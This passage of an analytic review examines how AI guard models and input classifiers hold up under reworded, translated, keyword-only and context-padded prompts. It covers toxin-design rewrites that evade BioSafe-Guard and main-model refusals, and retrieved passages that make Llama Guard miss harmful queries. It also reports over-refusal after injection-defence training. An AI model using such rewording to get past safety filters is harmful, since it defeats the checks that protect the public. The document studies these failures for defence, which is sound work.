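The first column covers all 631 prompts and the others cover 50, so the table doesn't show how many prompts changed classification when reworded. This limitation hardly matters for the guard models, because zero out of 50 has a Wilson interval of 0% to 7%, far below ShieldGemma's 50.9%. It matters more for BioSafe-Guard, whose 96% under the persona and synonym rewrites has an interval of 87% to 99%, which is compatible with almost no loss.

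Keyword removal lowered BioSafe-Guard's rate from 98.9% to 80%, with an interval of 67% to 89%, which is well below the original figure. BERT-base's rate of 54% is imprecise, with an interval of 40% to 67%.

Those two intervals just touch, but both classifiers apparently read the same 50 rewrites, so McNemar's test, which also works for two classifiers on the same prompts, is the better guide. The paper doesn't give verdicts prompt by prompt, but the totals are enough. BioSafe-Guard missed 10 prompts and BERT-base missed 23. In the case least favourable to BioSafe-Guard, BERT-base caught all 10 that BioSafe-Guard missed, and BioSafe-Guard caught all 23 that BERT-base missed:

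$$\chi^2=\frac{(23-10)^2}{23+10}\approx 5.1$$

Any other overlap gives a larger value, so the difference is significant in every case. Under concealed intent, however, BioSafe-Guard caught 46 prompts and BERT-base caught 41. By the same reasoning, that difference is significant only if BERT-base also missed all four prompts that BioSafe-Guard missed.

### Were the rewrites still prohibited requests?

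Quan and colleagues have indirect evidence that the rewrites preserved most of what the original prompts asked for. They gave the rewrites to seven language models and ran the resulting protein sequences through software that predicts whether a sequence is biologically plausible and toxic. For Gemini 3 Flash, 46% of the answers to the 50 original prompts passed every stage of this screen, compared with 36% to 40% of the answers to the rewrites. Nobody made the proteins to test these predictions.

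However, a classifier receives only the prompt, and for two of the rewrites the correct verdict is debatable. A stated research purpose can properly change the verdict, as the teacher's marking exercise does in the homework example, and a general safety policy may well permit what looks like ordinary drug research. A prompt without its specialist terms may describe many harmless proteins as well as the toxic one. Some of the guard models' misses in these two columns may therefore be disagreements about policy. The misses on the synonym rewrites are the hardest to justify, because those rewrites keep the same direct request and add no innocent purpose. ShieldGemma caught none of them, and Qwen3Guard caught 4%.

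The rewrites also got past some main models' refusal training. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the full set as originally worded. Only 2% of its answers to the 50 originals passed the screen, compared with 40% to 52% of its answers to the rewrites. The pass rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 0%. If a service relies on its main model to refuse what the input classifier misses, the same rewording can therefore defeat both protections.

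### The missing half of the test

The paper does not report any tests on rewritten harmless prompts, so the effect of these four rewrites on false alarms is unknown. BioSafe-Guard's good results could mean that it recognises the request despite the new wording, or that it flags any protein prompt written in an unfamiliar form.

BioSafe-Guard flagged 3 of 300 harmless protein-design prompts (1.0%) in their original wording, compared with 9.3% for ShieldGemma and 11.3% for Llama Guard 3. But a classifier with a low false-positive rate on prompts in its training format can have a high one on other prompts. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT-large on the same 600 prompts, and it flagged only 0.7% of the harmless protein-design prompts. When they put it in front of Gemini 3 Flash for a biology exam from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model's score dropped from 94.0% to 55.5%, which means the classifier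 had blocked about two fifths of the questions the model would have answered correctly. With BioSafe-Guard in front, the score was 93.2%.

That exam is the best available evidence that BioSafe-Guard doesn't simply flag unfamiliar biology. It can't replace a test on harmless prompts rewritten in the same four ways, because exam questions aren't requests to design a protein.

### Why biomedical training may help

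The choice of encoder made little difference on the original prompts. BioSafe-Guard caught 98.9%, BERT-base 97.8% and BERT-large 97.5%. Size alone brought no improvement, since BioSafe-Guard and BERT-large both have 340 million parameters and BERT-base has 110 million. The encoders differed much more on text unlike their 600 training prompts, such as the exam questions and the prompts without keywords.

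A likely reason is that 600 prompts are too few to teach a classifier much biology, so BERT relies largely on the words that happen to separate the two groups in those prompts. An encoder trained on biomedical papers may already place a general description of what a protein does close to the specialist term for it, so removing the term affects it less. Quan and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the 26-point gap under keyword removal. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of earlier training from that of size, because BERT-base differs from BioSafe-Guard in both and the paper gives no results for BERT-large on the rewrites. Equal performance on the original prompts doesn't prove that size is irrelevant on harder ones.

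The encoder's earlier training can't make up for everything missing from the 600 prompts. According to the classifier's model card, *BioSafe-Guard*, the prompts all follow one template, and the training data doesn't include other languages, role-play or requests spread over several messages.

### Ten errors at the dual-use boundary

Even without rewording, BioSafe-Guard missed 7 of the 631 SPIKE-Bench prompts. These misses resemble its failures under keyword removal. Each concerns a protein that the source database lists as a toxin but that scientists also study for ordinary purposes, such as antimicrobial drugs, hormone research or agriculture, and none of the prompts contains explicit threat vocabulary. The classifier's three false alarms involved harmless research proteins with suspicious-looking origins. One comes from tick saliva and is of interest for preventing blood clots, and the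 other two come from disease-causing bacteria.

Only one of the seven missed prompts scored near the threshold of 0.5, at 0.41. Another scored 0.19, and the other five scored below 0.02, where most harmless prompts lie. Lowering the threshold would barely help, and a service that sends uncertain cases to a stronger model would not send these. Quan and colleagues argue that no classifier can avoid such errors from the text alone, because the same words can serve a legitimate project or a dangerous one. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the low scores, because a well-calibrated classifier would give an ambiguous prompt a middling score.

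### Requests spread over a conversation

A user can also reword a request by splitting it across several messages. Quan and colleagues wrote 90 four-message conversations with harmful aims, 30 for each of three strategies, and had BioSafe-Guard score each message separately, without the earlier ones as context. The table shows the share of conversations in which BioSafe-Guard had flagged at least one message by the first, second, third and fourth message.

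| Strategy | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disclosure | 73.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Building up context | 76.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Persona | 3.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| All conversations | 51.1% | 92.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Conversations using the persona strategy open with innocent framing that a correct classifier should allow, so the 3.3% for that strategy is not a poor result. The high early figures for the other two strategies are somewhat doubtful for the same reason. If an opening message asked for nothing prohibited, flagging it was a false alarm, but it appears in the table as a success.

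Like the label flip rate, a cumulative rate tends to grow with each additional attempt. False alarms also accumulate, so an FPR of 1% per message becomes 3.9% over four independent messages. The paper includes no harmless conversations to compare with the 97.8%. Its conversations also don't establish what happens when each message is mild enough to pass. The researchers leave that case to classifiers that read the whole conversation.

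### When the rewording is ordinary

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the toxin-design rewrites to get past a safeguard. Ordinary changes of style seem to matter much less than these rewrites, at least for guards that can use other information. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 models that check the actions of AI agents. Each one reads the user's instruction and the agent's work so far, then decides whether the next step, such as sending an email, is safe. The researchers reworded only the instruction and did not change the 1,220 steps or their labels, so the correct verdict could hardly change.

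One study tested six English rewordings of each of 58 instructions: one with typing errors, four written by a language model in different styles, and one written by a person. It also included a placebo that changed only the spacing. The open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo and 14.9% under the human paraphrase, so only about 2 percentage points of the latter can be attributed to the paraphrase. Averaged over all six rewordings, the share of verdicts that changed exceeded the placebo rate by at most 1.4 percentage points for every general-purpose model, and by 3.5 points for ShieldAgent, a model built for checking agents.

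The small changes occurred mostly on harmless steps. The share of attacks missed rose significantly for only one combination of model and rewording, gpt-oss-120b with terse instructions, where it rose by 1.3 points. Politer, wordier instructions lowered the false-positive rate of one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, by 4.8 points and raised that of another, Qwen 3.5 9B, by 3.0 points, so averaging the two would have shown almost no effect.

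These results don't contradict the collapse on toxin-design prompts. An agent guard can detect danger in the action it is judging, which rewording doesn't change, but a classifier for toxin-design prompts has only the reworded text. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the extreme case, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the instruction entirely, so its perfect stability under rewording doesn't measure how well it interprets a reworded request.

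Two other tests suggest larger effects on text that a classifier must judge by itself. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found significant robustness problems in commercial moderation classifiers from OpenAI, Perspective, Google Cloud and Clarifai, but acknowledges that some of its perturbations may have changed how harmful the text was. In Pinneri and Louizos's tests on chatbots' answers, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard model had confidently classified as unsafe, and on fewer than 1% of those it had confidently classified as safe. If the original verdicts were right, paraphrasing mainly caused harmful answers to be classified as safe.

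### Translation

Translation replaces nearly every word but is meant to preserve the request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had the same 58 instructions translated into five languages, and every guard that reacted to rewording reacted more to translation. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average flip rate above placebo rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic.

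Changing the language of the instructions affected each model's errors differently. With Amharic instructions, Nemotron 3.5 30B flagged 5.0 percentage points more of the safe steps and missed no more attacks, while Nemotron Nano 9B missed 7.4 points more of the attacks. ShieldAgent improved in German, where its false-positive rate was 7.6 points below the 44% it had in English. The averages also hide much larger changes on some instructions. Translating a harmless request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of subsequent steps that the agent guard TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Because a few instructions account for so many of the changed verdicts, the researchers warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

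For an input classifier that judges the prompt itself, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives both error rates by language group. These are the figures for its 0.8-billion-parameter version:

| Language group | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
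| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

In the last two groups, the classifier flags about two thirds of permitted prompts. The 4-billion-parameter version's false-alarm rates are only slightly lower, at 52.6% and 60.7%, and it misses more harmful prompts in both groups. Three of the groups have false-alarm rates about equal to or lower than the English rate in the same table. The developers describe false alarms as a problem in every language other than English, but they compare these rates with an English rate of 4.3% from different benchmarks.

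The two bad figures may also describe only Hindi and Thai. The report's overall FPR of 23.9% equals the average over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. The developers point to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the classifier did far better on those languages, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

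*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) also found frequent false alarms. It tested a moderation classifier and three guard models in eleven languages, using implicit hate speech and harmless texts chosen for contrast. Depending on the language, the moderation classifier flagged between 39% and 62% of the harmless texts and missed between 19% and 54% of the hateful ones. The guard models did better, but were barely above chance in their weakest languages.

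Some researchers summarise such results as cross-lingual consistency, which *MrGuard* (2025) defines as the share of translated prompts that get the same verdict as the English version. This is 100% minus the flip rate, so, like the flip rate, it does not distinguish new false alarms from new misses.

Translation also makes some main models more likely to refuse a harmful request and others less likely. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the models' own refusals rather than input classifiers, giving 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of models from five families. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which fit the authors' expectation, based on earlier work, that failures would be most common in languages with little training data. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English.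 This pattern is less general than that count suggests, because 16 of the 22 are versions of Grok and many configurations are the same model with different sampling settings.

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, which treats each model as a pupil and each prompt as an exam question. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

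$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety and $\delta_{jL}$ is the adjustment to it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$, the difficulty of the language as a whole is $\gamma_L$, and any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language is $\tau_{iL}$. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

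A poor translation should affect $\tau_{iL}$. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in that term, so bad translations are not the main reason prompts behave differently across languages. However, native speakers found severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme values. A classifier may be right to classify those translations differently from the original prompts.

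## What happens with keyword-only queries and sensitive words?

Some people type keywords into a chatbot as they would into a search engine, entering "poker odds" instead of a full question. You can't tell from a query like this what the user wants to know about the topic, so whether a classifier should flag it depends on the policy.

Suppose the school with the homework helper also wants to keep its pupils away from gambling. It could set a topic rule that the helper does not discuss gambling, or an intent rule that the helper does not help pupils place bets. The topic rule prohibits the query "poker odds", but the intent rule permits it because a pupil may well need the odds for a probability lesson. Anthropic's first biology policy for Fable 5 was close to a topic rule, since it blocked almost every question in the field.

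Some errors are unavoidable under the rule about intent, as Quan and colleagues argue about dual-use proteins. If 980 pupils type "poker odds" for homework and 20 type it because they want to bet, the classifier receives 1,000 identical prompts. It can flag them all and raise 980 false alarms, or allow them all and miss the 20 from pupils who want to bet. A well-calibrated classifier would score the query 0.02 and allow it at any ordinary threshold.

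Some guard models have ways to handle unclear prompts. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for prompts whose verdict depends on the policy, as Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLiGuard*. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) train a guard model to develop a harmless and a harmful interpretation of each prompt and then compare them. This comparison can help when the prompt contains evidence for one interpretation, but a keyword-only query such as "poker odds" contains very little.

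### How reliance on words causes both errors

An invented classifier with only two listed words can make both kinds of error. It starts every prompt at −3, adds 4 if the prompt contains "kill", subtracts 0.5 if it contains "process", and ignores all other words. As in a probe, the function σ turns the total into a score:

$$\text{score}=\sigma(-3+4k-0.5p)$$

Here $k$ is 1 if "kill" appears and 0 otherwise, and $p$ does the same for "process". The threshold is 0.5.

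| Prompt | Total | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kill a Python process" | 0.5 | 0.62 | False alarm |
| "kill" | 1.0 | 0.73 | Flagged; correct verdict depends on the policy |
| A harmful request with neither word | −3.0 | 0.05 | Missed request |

Each word multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by $e$ raised to the word's weight. "Kill" multiplies them by $e^4$, or about 55, and "process" by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.6. A classifier could learn such weights from data in which "kill" appears mostly in harmful prompts and "process" slightly more often in harmless ones. Cutting the Python prompt down to "kill" raises its score by removing "process", the only word that lowered it.

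Adjusting the threshold or the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier can't separate two prompts that contain the same listed words. A threshold of 0.7 would let the Python prompt through, but it would also let through any threat that contains both words, which would score 0.62 too. Changing the weight of "process" has the same drawback.

Neural networks can take context into account, so they can learn that killing a process is harmless. How well they learn it depends partly on how often the training data shows a word in both senses. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, measure how one-sided a word's use is. If the word occurs $c_{\text{safe}}$ times in safe contexts and $c_{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones, its polarisation score is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

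$$\frac{|c_{\text{safe}}-c_{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_{\text{safe}}+c_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

When the researchers train their guard model, LEG, they increase the penalty for mistakes on words that have their usual label. The increase depends on a word's score, which is 0.9 for a word with 95 unsafe uses and 5 safe ones. There is no increase for "kill" in "How to kill a computer process?", because the word has its less common, harmless sense there. Giving extra weight to typical uses might strengthen the link the model learns between a word like "kill" and harm.

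LEG also marks the words it associates with an unsafe verdict. Islam and Surdeanu masked these words and ran the classifier again to find out how much the verdict depends on them. For the largest version of LEG, trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, F1 fell from 87.8% to 66.1% with one word masked and to 37.8% with three. On the WildGuardMix dataset, masking three words lowered F1 less, from 88.0% to 77.7%.

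A few words evidently strongly influenced the AEGIS2.0 verdicts. But the test keeps the original labels, even though a masked word may be the one that made the prompt harmful. "Write me a [blank] on the French Revolution" is no longer clearly a request for an essay, so a classifier that now allows it may be right, even though its verdict counts as an error in the F1 score.

### Fragments and figurative language

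Zaratiana and colleagues released GLiGuard, an encoder guard model with only 0.3 billion parameters, in May 2026. They read a selection of its errors on five benchmarks, each with its own labelling policy. They describe the patterns and give examples but report no rates.

Several false alarms involved short fragments. GLiGuard classed "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. It also flagged ordinary or figurative uses of sensitive words. For example, it classed a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, apparently because of the word "charge".

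Some apparent misses were also short fragments of longer conversations. The benchmark labels them unsafe because of the rest of the conversation, but GLiGuard received only the fragments, which looked harmless, and allowed them. A classifier that screens one prompt at a time can't be expected to match these labels.

Zaratiana and colleagues found many questionable labels among GLiGuard's errors. This doesn't establish their conclusion that its actual false positive rate is lower than its benchmark results suggest, because they read only the errors and not a random sample. They therefore could not find cases where GLiGuard matched a wrong label.

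GLiGuard's decision rule may add to the false alarms. The model gives one output for safety and another for the category of harm, and the system flags a prompt if either indicates a problem. Compared with using the safety output alone, this rule raised F1 from 93.4% to 97.7% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 95.8% to 99.0% on HarmBench. Those benchmarks consist largely of harmful prompts, so any rule that flags more prompts has an advantage on them. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which also contains many harmless texts, F1 fell from 73.0% to 69.0%.

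### Harmless prompts with several trigger words

NotInject consists of harmless prompts that contain words common in prompt injection, such as "override". Prompt injection is text designed to make a model abandon its developer's instructions. The test assumes a policy against actual injection attempts, so every flag is a false alarm. It has three sets of 113 prompts, with one, two and three trigger words per prompt respectively.

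In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight guard models on all three sets. The table gives the number of false alarms out of 113.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
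| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the number of trigger words increases from one to three, the false positive rate of Granite Guardian, an IBM model, rises from 1.77% to 10.62%. Qwen3Guard's rate rises from 0% to 3.54%, and the rate for LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, stays at 0%.

Most of these differences come from only a few prompts. Granite's increase is too large to be explained by chance, but Qwen3Guard's could be. If Qwen3Guard's four false alarms had been equally likely to fall in the first or the third set, all four would have landed in the same set about 12% of the time. LLaDA-Guard had no false alarms on 113 prompts, but the Wilson interval for that result is 0% to 3.3%, so its true rate on such prompts could still be a few per cent.

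LLaDA-Guard reaches its verdicts in an unusual way. Most guard models read the prompt and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard compares how well each label explains the prompt:

$$s=\log p(\text{prompt}\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{prompt}\mid\text{safe})$$

To estimate the two terms, the system hides about 15% of the tokens at random. It measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens with the prompt labeled "safe" and again with it labeled "unsafe", then averages the results over three random selections. If the "unsafe" label makes the hidden tokens easier to predict, $s$ is positive and the system flags the prompt.

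If each word's probability depended only on the label, $s$ would be a sum of fixed word weights, as in the invented linear classifier. But LLaDA-Guard's probabilities also depend on the surrounding words. Next to "a Python process", the word "kill" should be about as predictable under either label, so it should add little to $s$.

It is unclear whether this method explains the absence of false alarms on NotInject. Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model predict the label directly, as other guards do. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, F1 was nearly the same with direct prediction (88.6%) as with the full method (88.8%). They don't report direct prediction on NotInject, but ShieldGemma, which predicts the label directly, also raised no false alarms on that benchmark.

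### Classifiers built to detect injection

The guards in that comparison look mainly for harmful content, so they have no special reason to react to words like "override". Detectors built specifically for prompt injection do much worse on the same prompts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five of them on the three-trigger set from NotInject and then on the same 113 prompts with the trigger words removed. They also ran the detectors on several thousand ordinary harmless prompts. These are the false positive rates:

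| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the better ones to compare for the effect of trigger words, because their prompts differ only in those words. Li and colleagues instead compare the first two columns, which contain different prompts. In the better comparison, the effect varies widely between classifiers. Removing the words eliminated more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms and nearly all of PromptGuard2's. LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of the prompts without them, so its high rate must come mainly from something else in the NotInject prompts. Deepset's rate fell by the equivalent of one prompt.

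The paper's text gives a rise of 40 to 50 percentage points from a single trigger word, but the test prompts contained three each. Only ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard show a rise that large, measured against ordinary prompts. The researchers planned a control using harmless technical terms instead, and they say these had no such effect, but their tables don't include the results.

### Models trained to resist injection

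Li and colleagues also tested main models fine-tuned to resist injection. These models don't screen prompts for another model, so the results are only indirect evidence about input classifiers. The researchers used two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

For the trigger-word test, they asked each model whether a prompt was an injection. On the three-trigger set, the share of harmless prompts wrongly identified as injections was:

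| Base model | No defence training | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 7.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 15.0% | 0% |

The increases are much smaller than for the worst detectors, and one model improved. With 113 prompts, the rise from 7.1% to 12.4% is six more false alarms.

The second test measured position bias, a tendency to reject text because it comes late in a prompt. The researchers put two unrelated exam questions in each prompt and counted how often the model failed to give a usable answer to each. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Mistral failed on 2.7% of first questions and 2.3% of second questions before SecAlign training. After SecAlign training, the figures were 1.1% and 89.6%. With StruQ, they were 2.4% and 62.2%.

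The Llama results look similar, with StruQ failing on 6% of first questions and 90% of second questions, but they are harder to interpret. The Llama prompts put the second question in a separate input section. StruQ trains a model to prioritize the instruction section over the data section, so ignoring the second question may be the intended result of the training. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the instruction, so their results are better evidence of position bias.

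In the third test, which concerned topic, Li and colleagues argue that defence training harms performance on subjects missing from the training data. They report that Mistral's average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. This is weak evidence of a separate topic bias. The averages match those from the two-question prompts, so they seem to reflect the same failures on second questions, and the experiment has no comparison with familiar topics.

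The researchers did not run the position and topic tests on the five detectors, so the results don't establish that prompt-screening classifiers have either bias.

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a follow-up, reports more frequent refusals of harmless text with security vocabulary. It used 61 technical texts that contain phrases such as "override timeout settings". Llama 3 8B refused none of them before defence training, 70.5% after StruQ and 24.6% after SecAlign. For Mistral, the figures were 0%, 54.5% and 36.1%. These numbers need some caution, because a rate of 54.5% is impossible with 61 texts (33 refusals would give 54.1% and 34 would give 55.7%). The paper's rates of 0.6% and 0.2% for two versions of Llama 3.1 are also impossible.

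### XSTest and similar benchmarks

XSTest tests alarming words more generally, using 250 harmless prompts, many with words such as "kill" in an innocent sense, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Its labels assume a policy based on what the user is asking for, so a harmless question is permitted whatever words it contains.

Papers on guard models often report only an F1 score for all 450 prompts, but that is enough to work out an upper limit on the FPR. If the classifier misses none of the 200 harmful prompts, every error is a false alarm, and the number of false alarms is

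$$FP=400\left(\frac{1}{F_1}-1\right)$$

Any missed request would reduce that number. The table applies this limit to the F1 scores that Lek and colleagues report. The last column gives the FPR on PHTest, a set of machine-written prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The researchers used only the prompts labelled harmless, leaving out those labelled controversial.

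| Guard model | XSTest F1 | Highest possible XSTest FPR | PHTest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 94.6% | 9% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.8% | 16% | 19.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 88.8% | 20% | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.4% | 21% | 5.2% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 85.5% | 27% | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 83.4% | 32% | 6.8% |

WildGuard has the best XSTest score in the table, with an FPR of at most 9%, but it flags 23% of harmless prompts on PHTest. Doing well on one set of alarming words therefore doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Qwen3Guard's 19.8% may be partly due to the researchers using its strict mode, which treats "controversial" prompts as unsafe.

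ShieldGemma 27B flags only 2.0% of the PHTest prompts, but its F1 on XSTest is only 41.2%. If its FPR on XSTest is about as low as on PHTest, it must miss roughly three quarters of the harmful prompts. The two Llama Guard models have a milder version of this problem. They raise few false alarms on PHTest, but their F1 scores on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with a chatbot, are only 54.0% and 51.2%, compared with 77.6% for LLaDA-Guard.

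### What these tests suggest about bare keywords

None of these experiments measured how classifiers treat keyword-only queries. The closest is another test by Lek and colleagues, who revealed XSTest prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and recorded the score after each step. With the conventional guard models, the score often jumped from low to almost certain as soon as an alarming phrase appeared. LLaDA-Guard's score usually changed more gradually.

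Such a jump suggests that the same phrase alone might trigger a flag. But the test used the opening of a sentence, not a list of search terms, and an unfinished sentence often has no correct verdict. The researchers plot the results as curves and give no flag rate for short fragments.

LLaDA-Guard's advantage may also shrink as prompts get shorter, because it uses the surrounding words to predict each hidden one. A single-token prompt has no surrounding words, so its score depends only on the probability the model assigns to that token under each label. The method then works like the word weights in the linear classifier.

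The NotInject and PHTest results show that sensitive words can cause false alarms even when a full sentence makes the harmless purpose clear. A bare keyword lacks that context, so the same classifiers may well flag it more often. These results aren't enough to estimate how much more often, because a classifier's response to very short text also depends on the short examples in its training data. GLiGuard's errors confirm that fragments can cause false alarms, but those fragments came from conversations, and without rates they don't show how common the problem is.

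There is even less evidence about missed harmful requests. NotInject and PHTest contain only harmless prompts. Quan and colleagues removed specialist terms from harmful prompts, which is the opposite change, because keyword-only queries keep those terms and drop the rest. Markov and colleagues cut harmful texts to short fragments, but they kept only fragments that still scored above 0.8, so their method could not measure how many short harmful queries a classifier misses.

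A direct test would need new labels. The homework helper's prohibited essay request and its permitted question about the French Revolution can both shrink to "French Revolution causes", so if both keep their original labels, the classifier will get one of them wrong whatever it decides. The same problem would arise with the paired counterfactuals that some developers use to reduce reliance on trigger words, since the two prompts in a pair share most of their vocabulary. The tester would need a written policy for deciding whether each set of keywords is permitted, prohibited or too ambiguous to label. For the ambiguous ones, it would be useful to report the share that the classifier flags on each topic, which a service can compare with what it knows about the people who type them.

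## What happens when irrelevant text surrounds the request?

Many services add text to a prompt before the main model reads it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the service searches documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt so the model can base its answer on them. Users also paste in emails, articles and code. An input classifier that reads the combined text has to judge a request that may take up only one line of it.

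Even harmless text around a request changes some of the verdicts guard models give. When it changes the verdict on a harmful request, the model usually misses one it would otherwise have caught.

### Five Wikipedia passages

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and gave each one to five guard models, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages. They chose the passages with BM25, a standard search method that finds text sharing words with the query. Three of the models were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, prompted with Llama Guard's instructions.

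The researchers then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that sound alarming, from XSTest and a similar benchmark called OR-Bench.

| | Harmful queries | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | about 14% |
| Average share of flips that were negative | 72% | 33% |
| Range of that share across models | 61% to 89% | 10% to 57% |
| Effect on errors | FNR rose | FPR fell |

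On harmful queries, the flip rate ranged from 3% to 24%. The paper says that adding the passages "degrades the FNR by 7.3%", which almost certainly means percentage points. Llama Guard 4 flipped on 24% of the harmful queries, and about 90% of those flips were from unsafe to safe, so its FNR rose by about 19 points. That alone raises the average across the five models by almost 4 points.

The passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", and She and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Guard models may associate informational prose with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when the input is complicated.

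The passages also make verdicts less consistent. Of the verdicts that flipped, 28% on harmful queries and 33% on harmless ones changed from "safe" to "unsafe", which a uniform drop in scores would never cause. A service could compensate for a uniform drop by lowering the threshold for prompts that contain the passages, but a new threshold can't correct the inconsistency.

Llama Guard 4 flipped most often on harmful queries but least often on harmless ones. A likely reason for the low rate on harmless queries is that it already allowed most of them, so the passages had few false alarms to remove. The two gpt-oss models, by contrast, missed the fewest harmful queries and raised the most false alarms.

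### The number and relevance of the passages

The researchers varied the number of added passages from one to ten to test whether the length of the added text matters. A single passage caused most of the flips. Adding more barely changed the flip rates of Llama Guard 3 and the two gpt-oss models, had a mild effect on Llama Guard 2, and affected Llama Guard 4 the most. The researchers conclude that length is probably not the main cause of the flips.

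That conclusion fits the flip rates better than it fits the missed requests. With one passage, 50.4% of Llama Guard 3's flips were negative, so the new misses and the corrections almost cancelled out. With ten passages, 75.1% were negative. At a constant flip rate of 10%, the rise in FNR would grow from less than 0.1 points to about 5 points. For Llama Guard 4, the negative share rose from 55.1% to 94.7%. Extra passages therefore made both models miss more requests, even though Llama Guard 3's flip rate hardly changed.

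The large effect of the first passage may also come from the template used in the prompts with passages, which instructed the main model to answer the question using the documents. The plain queries didn't include this template. The study didn't test the template without passages, so it can't separate the two effects.

Another possible cause is distraction, meaning that text on a related topic interferes with the classifier's reading of the request. The researchers tested this by replacing the relevant passages with random ones from the same Wikipedia collection. Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models flipped less often with random passages, as expected if distraction were the cause. But Llama Guard 4 flipped more often, and Llama Guard 2 slightly more often, so neither the relevance of the passages nor their irrelevance explains the results for all five models.

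Contriever, a search method that matches passages by meaning rather than by shared words, produced fewer flips than BM25 in all five models, but many remained.

### Two attempted remedies

The researchers first tried giving the gpt-oss models more room to reason before reaching a verdict. This lowered the flip rate of gpt-oss-120b by only about 0.5 percentage points. A smaller share of its flips were negative, but its false negative rate was still higher than without the passages. In about 20% of cases, the smaller gpt-oss-20b used up its token allowance while reasoning and gave no verdict.

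The researchers also rewrote the guard models' instructions, telling them to ignore any retrieved passages in the prompt and judge only the user's query. Three of the five models then flipped less often. However, in four of the five, a larger share of the flips were negative, so a lower flip rate did not necessarily mean fewer missed requests.

A service that retrieves the passages itself can take the simpler approach of screening the user's query before adding them. This doesn't help when the user pastes in the surrounding text, because the service then can't easily tell which part is the request. It also leaves the passages unscreened, so the service would need a separate check for harmful instructions hidden in them.

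### Truncation

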